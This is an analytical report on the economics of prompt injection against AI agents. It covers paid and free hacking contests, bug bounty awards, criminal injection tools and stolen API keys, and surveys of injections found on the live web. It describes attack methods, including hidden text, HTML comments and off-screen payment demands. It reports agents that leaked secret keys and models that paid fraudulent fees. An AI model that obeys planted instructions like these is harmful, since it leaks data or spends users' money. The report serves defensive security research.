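Overconfidence would explain this, since each player could believe that his own message was better than average. Some presumably paid for the entertainment, as people do with lottery tickets. But entertainment is a more believable motive for sending a $10 message than a $400 one, and on the published schedule the last 82 messages brought in nearly half of all the fees. When the prize stood at $40,000, ForkLog's *AI Bot Challenge* reported that people were spending hundreds of dollars on messages. Many of these late players were probably trying to win the money.

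Players could also receive money without winning the prize. Starlog reports that if an hour passed without a new message after the first 1,500, the last sender would receive 10 percent of the pool and all players would share the rest according to how many messages they had sent. On the published schedule, each message would by then have been worth about $1,600, including those that had cost $10. But players would first have had to pay in about $3.8 million without anyone winning.

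The refund may have mattered more. It came in a new token, FAI, whose price rose about 6,000-fold between the day after the game began and early January, according to Plisio's *Freysa AI Explained*. Someone who received $1.50 of tokens at the lowest price and sold at the peak would have made over $9,000 from one failed message. Plisio is a payment company with an interest in the crypto trade. Nobody could have counted on such a rise, but a player who hoped for even a small part of it had a reason to send messages that were unlikely to win.

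The average player sent only 2.5 messages, so the fee probably held down the number of attempts. Speaking as the agent, the developers told The Block that they capped the fee at $20 in the second game because the costs of the first had scared many people off. Even Freysa's first fee was 10,000 times the 0.1 cents per email that Laurie and Clayton thought spammers could afford. A fee that high would end almost any mass campaign, but it did not protect Freysa's wallet.

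### Later paid games

Players won the second game in a similar way and took $12,920. At the maximum fee of $20, an attempt broke even if it had a 0.15 percent chance of success. In the third game, the fee could rise to $200, and the developers gradually revealed the agent's instructions over seven days. The winner received $20,843 for getting the agent to say "I love you" in a five-message conversation. This is a weaker test of security because saying the words did not break a rule against giving money away. Bankless describes the fourth game, which had a prize of more than $200,000, as a contest for influence among AI "twins". It did not require anyone to hack a guarded wallet.

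Other projects have built the same idea into a marketplace. In Nethermind's *Teeception* (2024), a defender writes an agent's instructions, stakes a bounty on them, and earns 20 percent of the fees attackers pay until one succeeds. A defender who stakes $1,000 recovers it from fees only after attackers have spent $5,000. JailbreakMe's *Quick Start* describes tournaments with priced messages and automatic payouts. Such a market could produce something close to a safe's rating, measured in the dollars attackers spent before an attack succeeded. Both descriptions give rules but no outcomes, so the three Freysa games remain the main evidence on paid attempts.

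### HackMyClaw

Challenges that are free to enter attract far more people. In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI assistant called Fiu an email address and invited strangers to try to make it reveal a file of secrets. Fiu ran Claude Opus 4.6 on OpenClaw, a framework for personal agents. It had fifteen lines of instructions to keep the file secret and not to run commands from emails. The prize started at $100, according to *Someone's Trying to Jailbreak My Cousins (And I'm Here For It)*, and hentrep writes in *HackMyClaw* that it rose to $1,000 when the security company Abnormal AI became a sponsor.

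Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, counted 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders trying to hack his AI assistant in three days, none of which worked. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, reports a final total of 6,000 attempts and no leaks. A successful defense can still cost the defender more than the attackers. Irarrázaval had spent $500 on running the model, or about 8 cents per email, while the senders paid nothing. Google also suspended his account for several days because of the traffic.

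If all 6,000 attempts were equally likely to succeed and the true success rate were 0.05 percent, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no leak. The result therefore doesn't rule out success rates up to roughly 0.05 percent. At that rate, an attempt is worth 50 cents to someone seeking the $1,000 prize, but $500 to the attacker who values an executive's mailbox at $1 million, which is slightly more than Freysa's highest fee. The true rate may be far lower, but 6,000 failures do not show that this attacker would lose money.

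The conditions also made Fiu unusually hard to fool. After a few hundred attacks, it began to dismiss emails as probable injections without processing them, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it noted in its memory that the volume of email suggested an organized security exercise. An ordinary assistant that receives one malicious email among a day's invoices gets no such warning. Most senders tried only once, and Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would have been more dangerous. He also suspects that a weaker model would have failed.

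A challenge can also end with no successful attacks because software blocks the action the attackers want. Uchibeke's *APort Vault CTF* reports 879 attempts and no wins on the hardest level of his simulated bank, a level that carried a $5,000 prize. The agent on that level had no permission to make transfers, so the software refused every payment whatever the model did.

### LLMail-Inject

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject was also free, but it gave players detailed feedback. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated assistant that answers questions about a user's mailbox. The player writes one email that goes into the mailbox. The attack succeeds if the assistant, while handling an innocent request such as summarizing recent messages, sends a specified text to a specified address without setting off a detector. In the hardest scenario, the assistant also has to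 find a profit forecast in another email and include it.

Players knew which defense they faced but could not see what the model wrote. After each try, they learned whether the assistant had retrieved their email, whether a detector had caught it, whether the assistant had tried to send a message, and whether the address and text were right. Such feedback helps an attacker solve the steps one at a time.

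The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Each of its 40 levels combined a scenario, a defense and a model, either Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini. Players made 370,724 submissions, and 3,018 (0.8 percent) succeeded. Over both phases, 839 participants submitted 208,095 distinct prompts.

| Defense | How it works | Teams that beat it | Average tries before first success |
|---|---|---|---|
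| Prompt Shield | A classifier trained to recognize injections | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | Marks emails as data | 53% | – |
| TaskTracker | Looks for signs inside the model that its task has changed | 44% | 159 |
| LLM judge | Asks another language model to spot injections | 32% | 506 |
| All combined | An email has to pass every defense | 17% | – |

The percentages are for the hardest scenario on GPT-4o-mini and cover only the more persistent teams, which had tried at least one level in each scenario. The averages cover all four scenarios and leave out teams that never succeeded, so the true effort per success was higher.

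Even a modest fee of $10 per try would have made 506 tries cost $5,060, just over half of the $10,000 prize pool. But much of the effort was needed only once. Teams took about 157 tries to beat Prompt Shield in the first scenario and only about 50 in each of the others, apparently because they reused what they had learned.

The detectors blocked about 21,400 emails that met every other requirement for a successful attack, seven times as many as got through. They also forced attackers into a trade-off, because text subtle enough to pass a detector is often too subtle to make the model act. The assistant tried to send a message after 19 percent of the emails that the detectors caught, but after only 4 percent of those they missed.

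A second phase in March and April 2025 used improved detectors and a blocklist of earlier successful attacks and paraphrases of them. The success rate fell to 0.3 percent, and nobody beat GPT-4o-mini when it was protected by all the defenses combined. The two phases had different levels and players, so the drop does not precisely measure how much the defenses improved. When Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the defenses on 1,000 real emails from the Enron collection, 10 percent were flagged as attacks by at least one defense, which they consider too many false alarms for a deployed product.

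Success was concentrated in a few teams. Nearly 300 teams took part in the main phase, but MSRC's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) reports that the top four each solved 35 or 36 of the 40 levels. Two of the four came from the security company Trend Micro, and one of those credited its early lead to experience in building injection detectors. The 0.8 percent therefore averages the results of beginners, people only probing the defenses, and a few experts who could solve nearly every level, so it greatly understates the risk to a company whose likely attackers are experts.

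### What contests reveal about criminals

| Challenge | Fee per attempt | Attempts per person | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa, first game | $10 to $449 | 2.5 | 1 of 482 |
| HackMyClaw | None | about 3 | 0 of about 6,000 |
| LLMail-Inject, main phase | None | about 600 | 3,018 of 370,724 |

The fee may not fully explain the difference between Freysa and LLMail-Inject, because people gave up on HackMyClaw almost as quickly as on Freysa, although it was free. HackMyClaw's senders got little feedback and had only one target, while LLMail-Inject offered 40 levels, a leaderboard and a detailed result for every try. An attacker who learns nothing from a failure may stop even if the next attempt is free. Withholding feedback is also much easier for a defender than charging a fee.

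Prize money explains little of the effort in the free contests. If each submission to LLMail-Inject's main phase took just one minute, the prize pool paid about $1.60 an hour, and only four teams received any of it. Players told MSRC that they enjoyed the puzzle and learned from it. Gray Swan (2025) drew 1.8 million attempts to its agent contest with $171,800 in prizes, less than ten cents per attempt. A criminal with the same skills would expect a wage, so the same prize would buy far fewer attacks on a criminal market than it drew in a free contest.

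Contestants also run no legal risk because the organizer has invited them to attack, so their expected punishment *sL* in the profit formula is zero. Some people who would empty Freysa's wallet would never steal from a stranger's bank account. Even people who register may not try to attack. In *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*, Bozdemir and Bertollo report that only 217 of 504 registrants were active in a contest run by HackerOne and Hack The Box.

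Contestants are given information that a criminal has to work for. LLMail-Inject's players knew the user's request, the defense and the exact action they had to trigger. But a criminal can test attacks more easily. The contest's winner complained about not seeing the assistant's replies and said that "an attacker would test on their own accounts first". Freysa's players paid for each live attempt, but they could also rehearse by copying its public code and practicing on a similar model, and the fee did not make that more expensive. The 482 messages count only live attempts, and nobody knows how much rehearsal preceded them.

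Freysa's players also used direct injection. The other two challenges delivered their injections by email, but only LLMail-Inject also had the assistant working on an innocent user's task. LLMail-Inject is the closest of the three to the attacks companies worry about, though both its models are now far behind current ones.

But its players had nothing to steal. A successful attack only made the assistant send a harmless message, and the reward was a place on the leaderboard or a share of the prize. Freysa held real money, but its wallet sent the winner the full prize in a cryptocurrency transfer that no bank could freeze or reverse, whereas someone who stole a file of passwords would still have to sell them.

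Contests also change the incentives for timing and reusing an attack. The first successful attack on Freysa ended the game, so it could pay only once, whereas a criminal can often reuse a working attack. A player with a working attack at message 300 could have used it to take $11,300, or waited for the prize to grow and risked losing it to someone else. If the winner did wait, the agent was easier to break than one success in 482 messages suggests.

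## Bug bounties and criminal prices as measures of attacker cost

Many software companies run bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who report security flaws. Criminals also sell one another tools for exploiting such flaws. Both markets put a price on breaking a system, so they might provide an estimate of the attacker's fixed cost *F* that does not depend on laboratory experiments.

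Schechter (2002) proposed using prices this way in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*. He defined the cost to break a system as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it. He suggested that a system nobody can break for less than $1,000 might be strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money. A footnote adds that the thief must not be able to spread his cost over ten or more thefts. Someone who collects $3 fees from hijacked agents would need 334 fees to recover $1,000, and a single web page might bring in that many.

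### What a reward can show

Suppose a company offers $500 for a working attack on a rival's product, and a tester sells it one. A criminal could have bought the same attack for $500, so the cost to break the rival's product is at most $500. The company doesn't need the rival's consent to make the offer. Schechter suggested that a trusted third party could confirm the purchase without telling the rival which flaw to fix.

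To show that its own product is harder to break, the company has to offer $500 for every new flaw, repair each one, and continue until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than $500 would have claimed the money, so breaking the product should then cost more than $500.

If the company doesn't know where to set the reward, Schechter recommends starting low and raising it. A tester who could find a flaw for $300 can't safely wait for the reward to reach $3,000, because another tester who needs $400 would claim it first. The reward at which the next report arrives is then a reasonable estimate of the cost of finding a flaw.

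An unclaimed reward is weaker evidence if testers doubt they will get it. Let *R* be the advertised reward and *a* the chance that the company accepts a report and pays in full. A tester who cares only about money starts work if:

expected cost of finding a flaw < *a* × *R*

If a bounty offers $7,500 with a 20 percent chance of payment, the expected reward is $1,500, so if nobody claims it, an attack probably costs more than that. The evidence is weaker if few skilled people have heard of the offer or tried to claim it, as with HackMyClaw's unclaimed $1,000.

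A claimed reward can mislead too. The tester may have spent more than he received because he expected a larger payment or wanted to present the work at a conference. The reward is an upper limit on what he thought the work was worth only if he knew the amount in advance and wanted nothing else. If the company chooses the amount after reading the report, the payment mostly reflects how much the company values it.

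Schechter's lower bound also requires that reports eventually stop. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla studied ordinary software and could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for long periods. Prompt injection seems worse, because blocking one injection may leave many rewordings that still work.

### What OpenAI and Google offer

OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March that covers third-party text that hijacks a user's agent into taking a harmful action or leaking sensitive information. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the top reward at $7,500, for a severe, consistently reproducible problem reported with clear recommendations for fixing it. OpenAI decides the amount at its discretion. According to DIGIT, the program rewarded two reports in its first few days, paying an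 average of $500. OpenAI's older program for conventional security flaws was paying an average of about $591.

To qualify for OpenAI's reward, an injection must work at least 50 percent of the time. An injection that makes one agent in ten pay the $3 fee is therefore ineligible, though a mass campaign could profit from it. An injection with the same success rate would also get into an executive's mailbox after about ten independent tries. If nobody claimed the reward, that would be evidence about the cost of a reliable injection, which neither the mass campaign nor the attacker targeting the executive needs.

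Google's program, which dates from October 2025, pays more. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists these rewards:

| Problem | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rogue actions in a flagship product | Up to $20,000 |
| Theft of sensitive data | $15,000 |
| Lesser problems, such as helping a phishing attack | Up to $5,000 |
| Maximum with bonuses for an exceptional report | $30,000 |

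Google's AI bug bounty program apparently doesn't pay for getting a model to follow planted text unless that leads to a harmful result. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are out of scope. But Google's own examples of qualifying reports, as OODA Loop describes them, include an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker.

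These rewards rise with the damage a flaw could do, which limits what anyone can infer from them about attacker cost. An injection that unlocks a door may take no more work to find than one that helps a phishing attack. By the time the program opened, Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products, but that total doesn't separate injections from other flaws. Google has since been restructuring its bug bounties to focus on complex memory-safety flaws, so the AI rewards may have changed as well.

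### Three awards for one attack pattern

The most informative figures for Anthropic and GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, are payments for real reports. In 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published an attack he called Comment and Control. Developers can have an agent automatically read posts on their GitHub projects. Guan planted injections in those posts and got three companies' agents to reveal secret keys, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

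| Agent | Where the injection was | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a proposed code change | $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Comments on a reported problem | $1,337 |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | An HTML comment that human readers don't see | $500 |

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes Google's payment as undisclosed, but Techzine and SecurityWeek both report $1,337. The number spells "leet", hacker slang for elite, so Google probably didn't choose it by estimating an attacker's costs.

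The awards vary 13-fold for what Guan regards as a single pattern. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that Google's agent is 13 times as hard to hijack as Anthropic's, as it would be if the awards tracked attacker cost. Anthropic rated the flaw as critical, at 9.4 out of 10 for severity, but paid only $100 for it in November 2025. One possible reason, according to *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, is that Anthropic's bounty program treats flaws in agent tools separately from flaws in model safety. GitHub first dismissed the report as a known issue it could not reproduce. It paid in March 2026 but classified the problem as a known design limitation.

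The $100 award does not show that a criminal could have paid someone $100 to develop the attack. Guan could not have known the amount when he began, and he got considerable publicity from the work. The three awards total $1,937, which would cover at most a few days of a security engineer's time.

The payments also did not lead to the kind of repair that Schechter's lower bound requires. Google added more warnings to its agent's standing instructions, and Anthropic blocked one command that the attack had used. Guan told SecurityWeek that the method should still work against Anthropic's agent with different text, although he had not tried a full bypass. According to The Next Web, none of the three companies published an advisory at the time, so people running older versions may not know that they are still exposed to the original injection.

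### Why phone exploits cost more

Apple raised its top bounty to $2 million in 2025, according to *What Is a Bug Worth?*, an unsigned online guide to the exploit market. The bounty is for a full chain, a series of linked flaws that gives the attacker control of a device. Apple's maximum is about 270 times OpenAI's top reward for a hijacked agent and 67 times Google's. Most reports to the three companies earn far less than these maximums.

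Part of the gap probably reflects real differences in attacker cost. Apple can afford to offer $2 million because very few people can claim it. If OpenAI offered that much for injections, and outsiders could find them for close to the $35 in computing that Chen and colleagues measured, it would have to withdraw the offer within days. A company's willingness to leave a high reward open is therefore some evidence that its product is expensive to break.

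But buyers would pay more for a phone exploit even if both attacks cost the same to find, because they expect to use it for longer. Suppose an attack earns $1,000 a day and has a fixed chance each day of becoming useless, because the developer patches it or someone else finds and exposes it. Ignoring interest, its value is the daily gain divided by that chance, as in Schechter and Smith's model of a serial thief. The attack is worth $500,000 if the chance is 1 in 500, but only $10,000 if it is 1 in 10.

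An injection is likely to be nearer the second figure, because developers can patch hosted models centrally, a victim or rival criminal who finds the injection can copy its text, and others may discover the same weakness independently. In August 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reported critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that an attacker could exploit through a single malicious GitHub issue. Guan had planted his injections in much the same place a few months earlier. Those flaws may not have been the same as his, but they suggest that a buyer of his attack would not have had exclusive use of it for long.

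*What Is a Bug Worth?* reports that government buyers, who pay the highest individual prices for exploits, generally demand exclusivity and require the seller to keep the exploit working. Their prices therefore include months of further work and a promise not to sell to anyone else, neither of which is included in a bounty for reporting an injection.

It would also be rational for an AI company to pay less for a report of a prompt injection than Apple pays for a report of a software flaw, even if the two attacks did equal harm. Apple can usually remove the flaws it pays to learn about, while the AI company may get only one more training example.

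### Injection tools for $150 a month

Criminals' prices avoid one problem with bounties, because the buyer wants to use the attack. In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described tools for sale on closed criminal forums that put indirect injections into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions started at around $150 a month. One tool wrote white text on a white background. Another produced a confidentiality agreement that looked ordinary, but its file also contained an instruction to send every spreadsheet to the attacker.

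This is roughly the attacker's $150 fixed cost in the $3 fee example, except that a subscriber pays it every month. At a 10 percent success rate, he needs 50,000 exposures a month to cover it. If a campaign takes three months to attract readers, he will have paid $450 by then.

The fee may not buy an injection that works. Hiding text in a PDF is easy, but getting a current agent to obey it is hard. Proofpoint, a security company, doubts that an agent would process the instruction in the confidentiality agreement, because of where it sits in the file. A buyer who still has to search for effective wording must add that cost to the subscription. Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, had not found any specific attack that used them. It speculates that criminals have little reason to switch while deceiving people still works well.

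The $150 for injection tools is also only an asking price, and buyers may not have paid it. Allodi (2018) avoided this problem for ordinary exploits by infiltrating a Russian criminal market and observing its activity directly.

Sellers of other criminal AI products have delivered very little for the money. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* reports on research by the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University, which found sellers charging $60 to $700 for general-purpose language models advertised as unrestricted AI for cyberattacks. The researchers examined the leaked source code of one such service and found that it ran an open model from the French company Mistral, instructed to play an AI without limits. Its answers summarized public articles on security, and the advertised port scanning and self-altering viruses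 did not exist.

About 200 of that service's 4,000 or more registered users had paid. If each paid once, at a price in the reported range, the seller took in between $12,000 and $140,000 for a product that was nearly useless for attacks. This one leaked service shows that a criminal tool can sell without working, though not how common that is. Even a completed sale, then, would not put an upper bound on the cost to break anything.

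Many buyers would struggle to tell whether a tool works. Sophos found people on these forums asking one another for help with basic setup. Buyers who can't test a tool should pay only what such tools are worth on average. If one tool in five works, and a working one would earn $750 a month, a buyer should offer at most $150 a month. The seller of a working tool would then get only a fifth of its value to one user, and may prefer to keep it for himself unless he can sell it to many people at once. The best injections might therefore never appear on a price list.

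### Stolen keys and the attacker's computing bill

Companies pay for commercial models through API keys, secret codes that identify the account to charge. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* describes MONST3R-AI, a tool that the security company Bitsight found on a restricted criminal forum. The buyer pastes in stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, sets a budget and supplies a list of targets. An agent then looks for ways to break into the targets, and the provider bills the keys' owners. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, figures that Bitsight could not verify.

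MONST3R-AI looks for conventional security flaws, but an attacker could use stolen keys to search for prompt injections just as well. The supply of stolen credentials seems large. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* analyzed data stolen from 5,871 infected computers and released in August 2026. It found thousands of valid session tokens, which let a thief use someone's account without logging in. Anthropic (2026) reports that a politically motivated hacker used stolen API keys in a campaign against several victims.

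Bitsight also found a reseller offering access to GLM, an open Chinese model, at 5.3 cents per million input tokens, compared with $1.12 from the official service. If an attacker could get the same 21-fold discount on all his computing, the search against Chen and colleagues' hardened model would cost about $62 instead of about $1,300. With $800 of labor, his total would fall from $2,100 to $862. The discount would more than cancel the roughly sixfold increase in computing cost from the hardening.

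Thieves have to steal or buy the keys, a seller may cheat them, and a key stops working once its owner notices the charges. But they don't risk losing their own accounts. If a provider notices someone rehearsing injections and closes the account, it cuts off the key's owner, and the attacker moves on to the next key. Spending limits and quick detection of stolen keys therefore raise attackers' costs, although they don't make an agent more resistant. They matter less against attackers who download an open model and run it on rented servers, where no provider can cut them off.

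### What an AI agent can earn from bounties

Computing costs can also be compared with bounties. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, rebuilt 25 real software systems containing 40 flaws for which companies had paid bounties of $10 to $30,485. The flaws were conventional. In one, a customer of an AI development platform could delete another customer's project because the code never checked who owned the project. In the hardest test, the researchers gave an agent the code, a running copy of the system and up to three attempts to find a flaw and write a working exploit. They credited the agent with the original bounty for each flaw it found.

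| Agent | Flaws found, of 40 | Bounties | Token cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o3-high | 5 | $3,720 | $123 | $3,597 |
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o4-mini | 2 | $2,400 | $70 | $2,330 |
| Claude Code | 2 | $1,350 | $185 | $1,165 |
| Researchers' own agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | $125 | $115 | $10 |
| Researchers' own agent with o3-high | 0 | $0 | $368 | −$368 |

The paper labels the token costs "per task", but they appear to be totals for all 40 tasks. It lists $44 for GPT-4.1, another model in the test, but the test's limits on the length and number of model calls would have kept that model's cost to about $12 per task at its launch price.

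The most successful agent spent about $25 on tokens, including failed attempts, for each flaw it found, and each flaw was worth an average of $744 in bounties. If tokens were the only cost, these bounties would overstate the cost of breaking the software about 30-fold. The models are now old, so today's agents would probably find more flaws.

Even two hours of setup and checking per system, at $50 an hour, would have added $2,500 in labor to the token costs. The agent with o3-high would still have made about $1,100, while the one with o4-mini would have lost $170. Bounties also go only to the first person to report a flaw. Somebody had already reported all of these flaws, and when several people run the same agent on the same code, most of them will earn nothing.

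HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* summarizes research with economists and policy specialists from MIT and Harvard, which found that better tools for discovering flaws reduce attackers' stockpiles of them more efficiently than price alone. HackerOne runs bounty programs, so it has no obvious interest in playing down rewards. OpenAI's automated attacker is such a tool for prompt injections.

Rewards can still affect what a finder does with an injection. If the injection were reliable enough to qualify, even OpenAI's early average payment of $500 would exceed the $150 profit on the $3 fee in the earlier example, and earning it would be legal. But a criminal who expects $1 million from one executive's mailbox could outbid every reward that OpenAI or Google has advertised for an injection.

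## Surveys of injections found on the live web and in software registries

Criminals advertise injection tools for about $150 a month, but the ads do not show that anyone uses the tools. Several research teams have searched for actual injections on web pages and in the registries that supply agents with tools. Most of the injections they found on the web were crude, and many came from website owners who were joking or wanted AI systems to leave their content alone.

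### Google's search of a web archive

In April 2026 Google published *AI threats in the wild*, a survey of Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots contain 2 to 3 billion pages each. The researchers first selected pages with well-known injection phrases, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions. Most of these pages were articles about prompt injection, so the researchers used Google's Gemini model to classify whether the phrase belonged to the page's subject or looked out of place, and people reviewed the results.

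Many of the injections were pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include extra context, and some businesses wanted assistants to recommend them over competitors. Other sites tried to keep agents away, including one that tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data or delete files, but these were no more sophisticated than the pranks. Security researchers had published data-stealing injections in 2025, but Google saw little sign that attackers were using them.

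The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts, so the increase is hard to interpret. A rise from 50 pages to 66 could easily be chance, and even a rise from 5,000 to 6,600, which is too large to be chance, might come from a single site adding the same text to every page.

Google attributes the low sophistication to attackers' costs and benefits. Attackers used to regard injection as exotic and difficult, and a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. In the profit formula, the fixed cost *F* was high and the expected gain per exposure was low. Google expects the gain to rise because more capable agents are more valuable targets, and the cost to fall because attackers are using their own agents to automate their work. The explanation is plausible, but the search did not measure attackers' costs or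 gains.

The method also misses a lot. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or refuse crawlers, which excludes most social media, and Google searched only for known phrases. The phrase search probably makes attackers look cruder than they are, because a careful attacker has good reason to avoid the blunt commands it detects.

### An academic count

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, provide the counts that Google left out. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases and manually reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. An agent that read 50 random pages a day would encounter an injected page about every seven years. Real agents don't choose pages at random, though, and an attacker can use search rankings to lead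 them to an injected page.

Two search engines for internet-connected machines yielded another 3,312 injections. The table covers all 15,387, some of which had more than one purpose:

| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt or corrupt the AI system's output | 8,894 |
| Keep personal or copyrighted content out of AI systems | 4,093 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
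| Steal data | 13 |

None of the categories covers unauthorized payments, so attempts like the $3 fee were presumably very rare in October 2025.

Site operators wrote 81 percent of the injections found in Common Crawl. Visitors planted only 220, or 1.8 percent, in comments and similar places, even though an account on someone else's platform often costs about ten cents. The low price of accounts has apparently not been enough to attract many attackers, although moderators may have deleted some comments, and Common Crawl doesn't include the social media sites where comments are most common.

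The number of injections is also a poor measure of how many people placed them. One template that sends users to a particular website appeared 1,262 times, all on a single host, and 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of the total.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of these injections by asking 13 models to summarize the pages containing them, with each page presented in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent. Closed commercial models did so in 0.6 percent of runs, and small open models in 8 percent when they received the page as plain text. The models had no tools, so these rates only show how often an injection changed a summary. Still, such low rates suggest that the people who wrote the injections either never tested them or did not much care whether they worked.

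### What security companies found

*Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) describes thirteen cases of prompt injection that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found on live sites. In the most elaborate, a page advertising military glasses contained 24 injections, hidden by different methods and written in several languages and encodings. The page was a scam, and the seller wanted an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack has worked.

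This seller had more reason than most to try hard, because he already had a way to take money from people and the injection only had to get his advertisement past a check. His take *v* did not depend on finding an agent that could pay.

The other cases include demands for a donation, a subscription, a $45 pair of running shoes and a $5,000 transfer. Some injections tried to delete databases, and one tried to get an AI recruiter to approve a candidate. In Unit 42's data, 28.6 percent of the intents were to produce irrelevant output, 14.2 percent to destroy data and 9.5 percent to evade content moderation. Unit 42 doesn't give the sample size. The percentages would fit 6, 3 and 2 cases out of 21, but they could also come from a larger sample.

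In April, Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, described ten injections that Forcepoint had found by searching live sites for common phrases. By apparent purpose, they were:

- two attempts to obtain money, one of $5,000 and one disguised as a donation
- one attempt to steal an API key
- one attempt to delete files
- one attempt to send an agent to a site's administration page
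- two attempts at promotion, one of a website and one of a consultant
- two attempts to stop an AI system from answering
- one attempt to change an AI system's output, which Sewani thinks may be a test for vulnerable systems

Some of these injections don't look like serious crimes. The one on the consultant's page also instructs AI systems to mention cows repeatedly. The one that tries to steal an API key instructs the agent not to reveal "the flag", the usual term for the hidden answer in a hacking contest, so it may be part of a puzzle. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes several of the ten as fairly innocuous.

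Sewani infers from templates shared between sites that someone is supplying organized tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition but no evidence of coordination. The repetition may come from people copying a famous phrase. Help Net Security notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Security companies sell protection against injections, so they benefit if the threat looks serious. Sewani reports no tests of the ten injections on any model, yet a later Forcepoint marketing page calls them "working attacks". Google's incentives are mixed because it sells both security services and agents that customers have to trust. The companies' counts cannot be added together because their lists overlap. The page that asks for $5,000 appears in both Unit 42's and Forcepoint's lists, and the page selling running shoes appears in both Unit 42's and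 Zscaler's.

### The $3 license fee in detail

The real site that demanded a $3 fee, which Zscaler reported in July 2026, had the payment instructions both in text positioned off the screen and in structured data meant for search engines. Some agents may give structured data more weight than ordinary page text. An agent could pay by card through Stripe or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. After a cryptocurrency payment, the page generated a fake license key, so the agent would have had no obvious reason to report a problem.

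In Zscaler's test, four of the 26 models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Human visitors saw the same offer, with the same two ways to pay, so the site could make money from careless programmers even if no agent ever paid. Adding hidden text for agents cost the site's owner almost nothing. For an attacker who already runs a scam against people, an injection is worthwhile even if the expected gain from agents is tiny.

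The payments in the attacker's wallet did not match the requested amount, so they are not evidence that an agent paid the fee. An agent could still have paid by card, because card payments would have gone to the Stripe account instead.

Later accounts have overstated the harm. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, claims that the campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler reported no losses, although it said its laboratory test demonstrated "measurable real-world impact".

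Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attackers may have deliberately chosen sums of $1 to $5. Payments this small are less likely to trigger a fraud alert or make the user suspicious, and they fall within the spending limits people typically set for their agents.

A $45 demand brings in 15 times as much per success as a $3 demand, so the smaller demand earns more per exposure only if agents pay it more than 15 times as often. A $5,000 demand brings in about 1,667 times as much as a $3 demand. If 1 percent of agents could pay $3 without approval, a $5,000 demand would earn as much even if only about six agents in a million could pay it, assuming both demands succeed equally often with agents able to pay. The main advantage of small sums is therefore probably that they let a campaign run longer before someone reports it.

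Banker's explanation is a guess. The attacker may have set the price for human visitors, who would expect a minor software license to be cheap, or may have been testing different prices. Zscaler used a GitHub account to link the $3 page to nine similar sites, including the shoe page, which had asked for $45 when Unit 42 examined it.

Detection also seems to have been slow. The code repository that linked to the shoe page was still on GitHub in July, four months after Unit 42 published the page's address.

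Zscaler also found a site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text was meant to make AI systems recommend it as the official site. GPT-5.4 accepted the site as legitimate when the researchers left the real DeBank site out of the comparison, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it saw only the fake page. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when they also had the real one. For well-known services, a list of genuine addresses may be an easy defense.

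### Tool servers and agent skills

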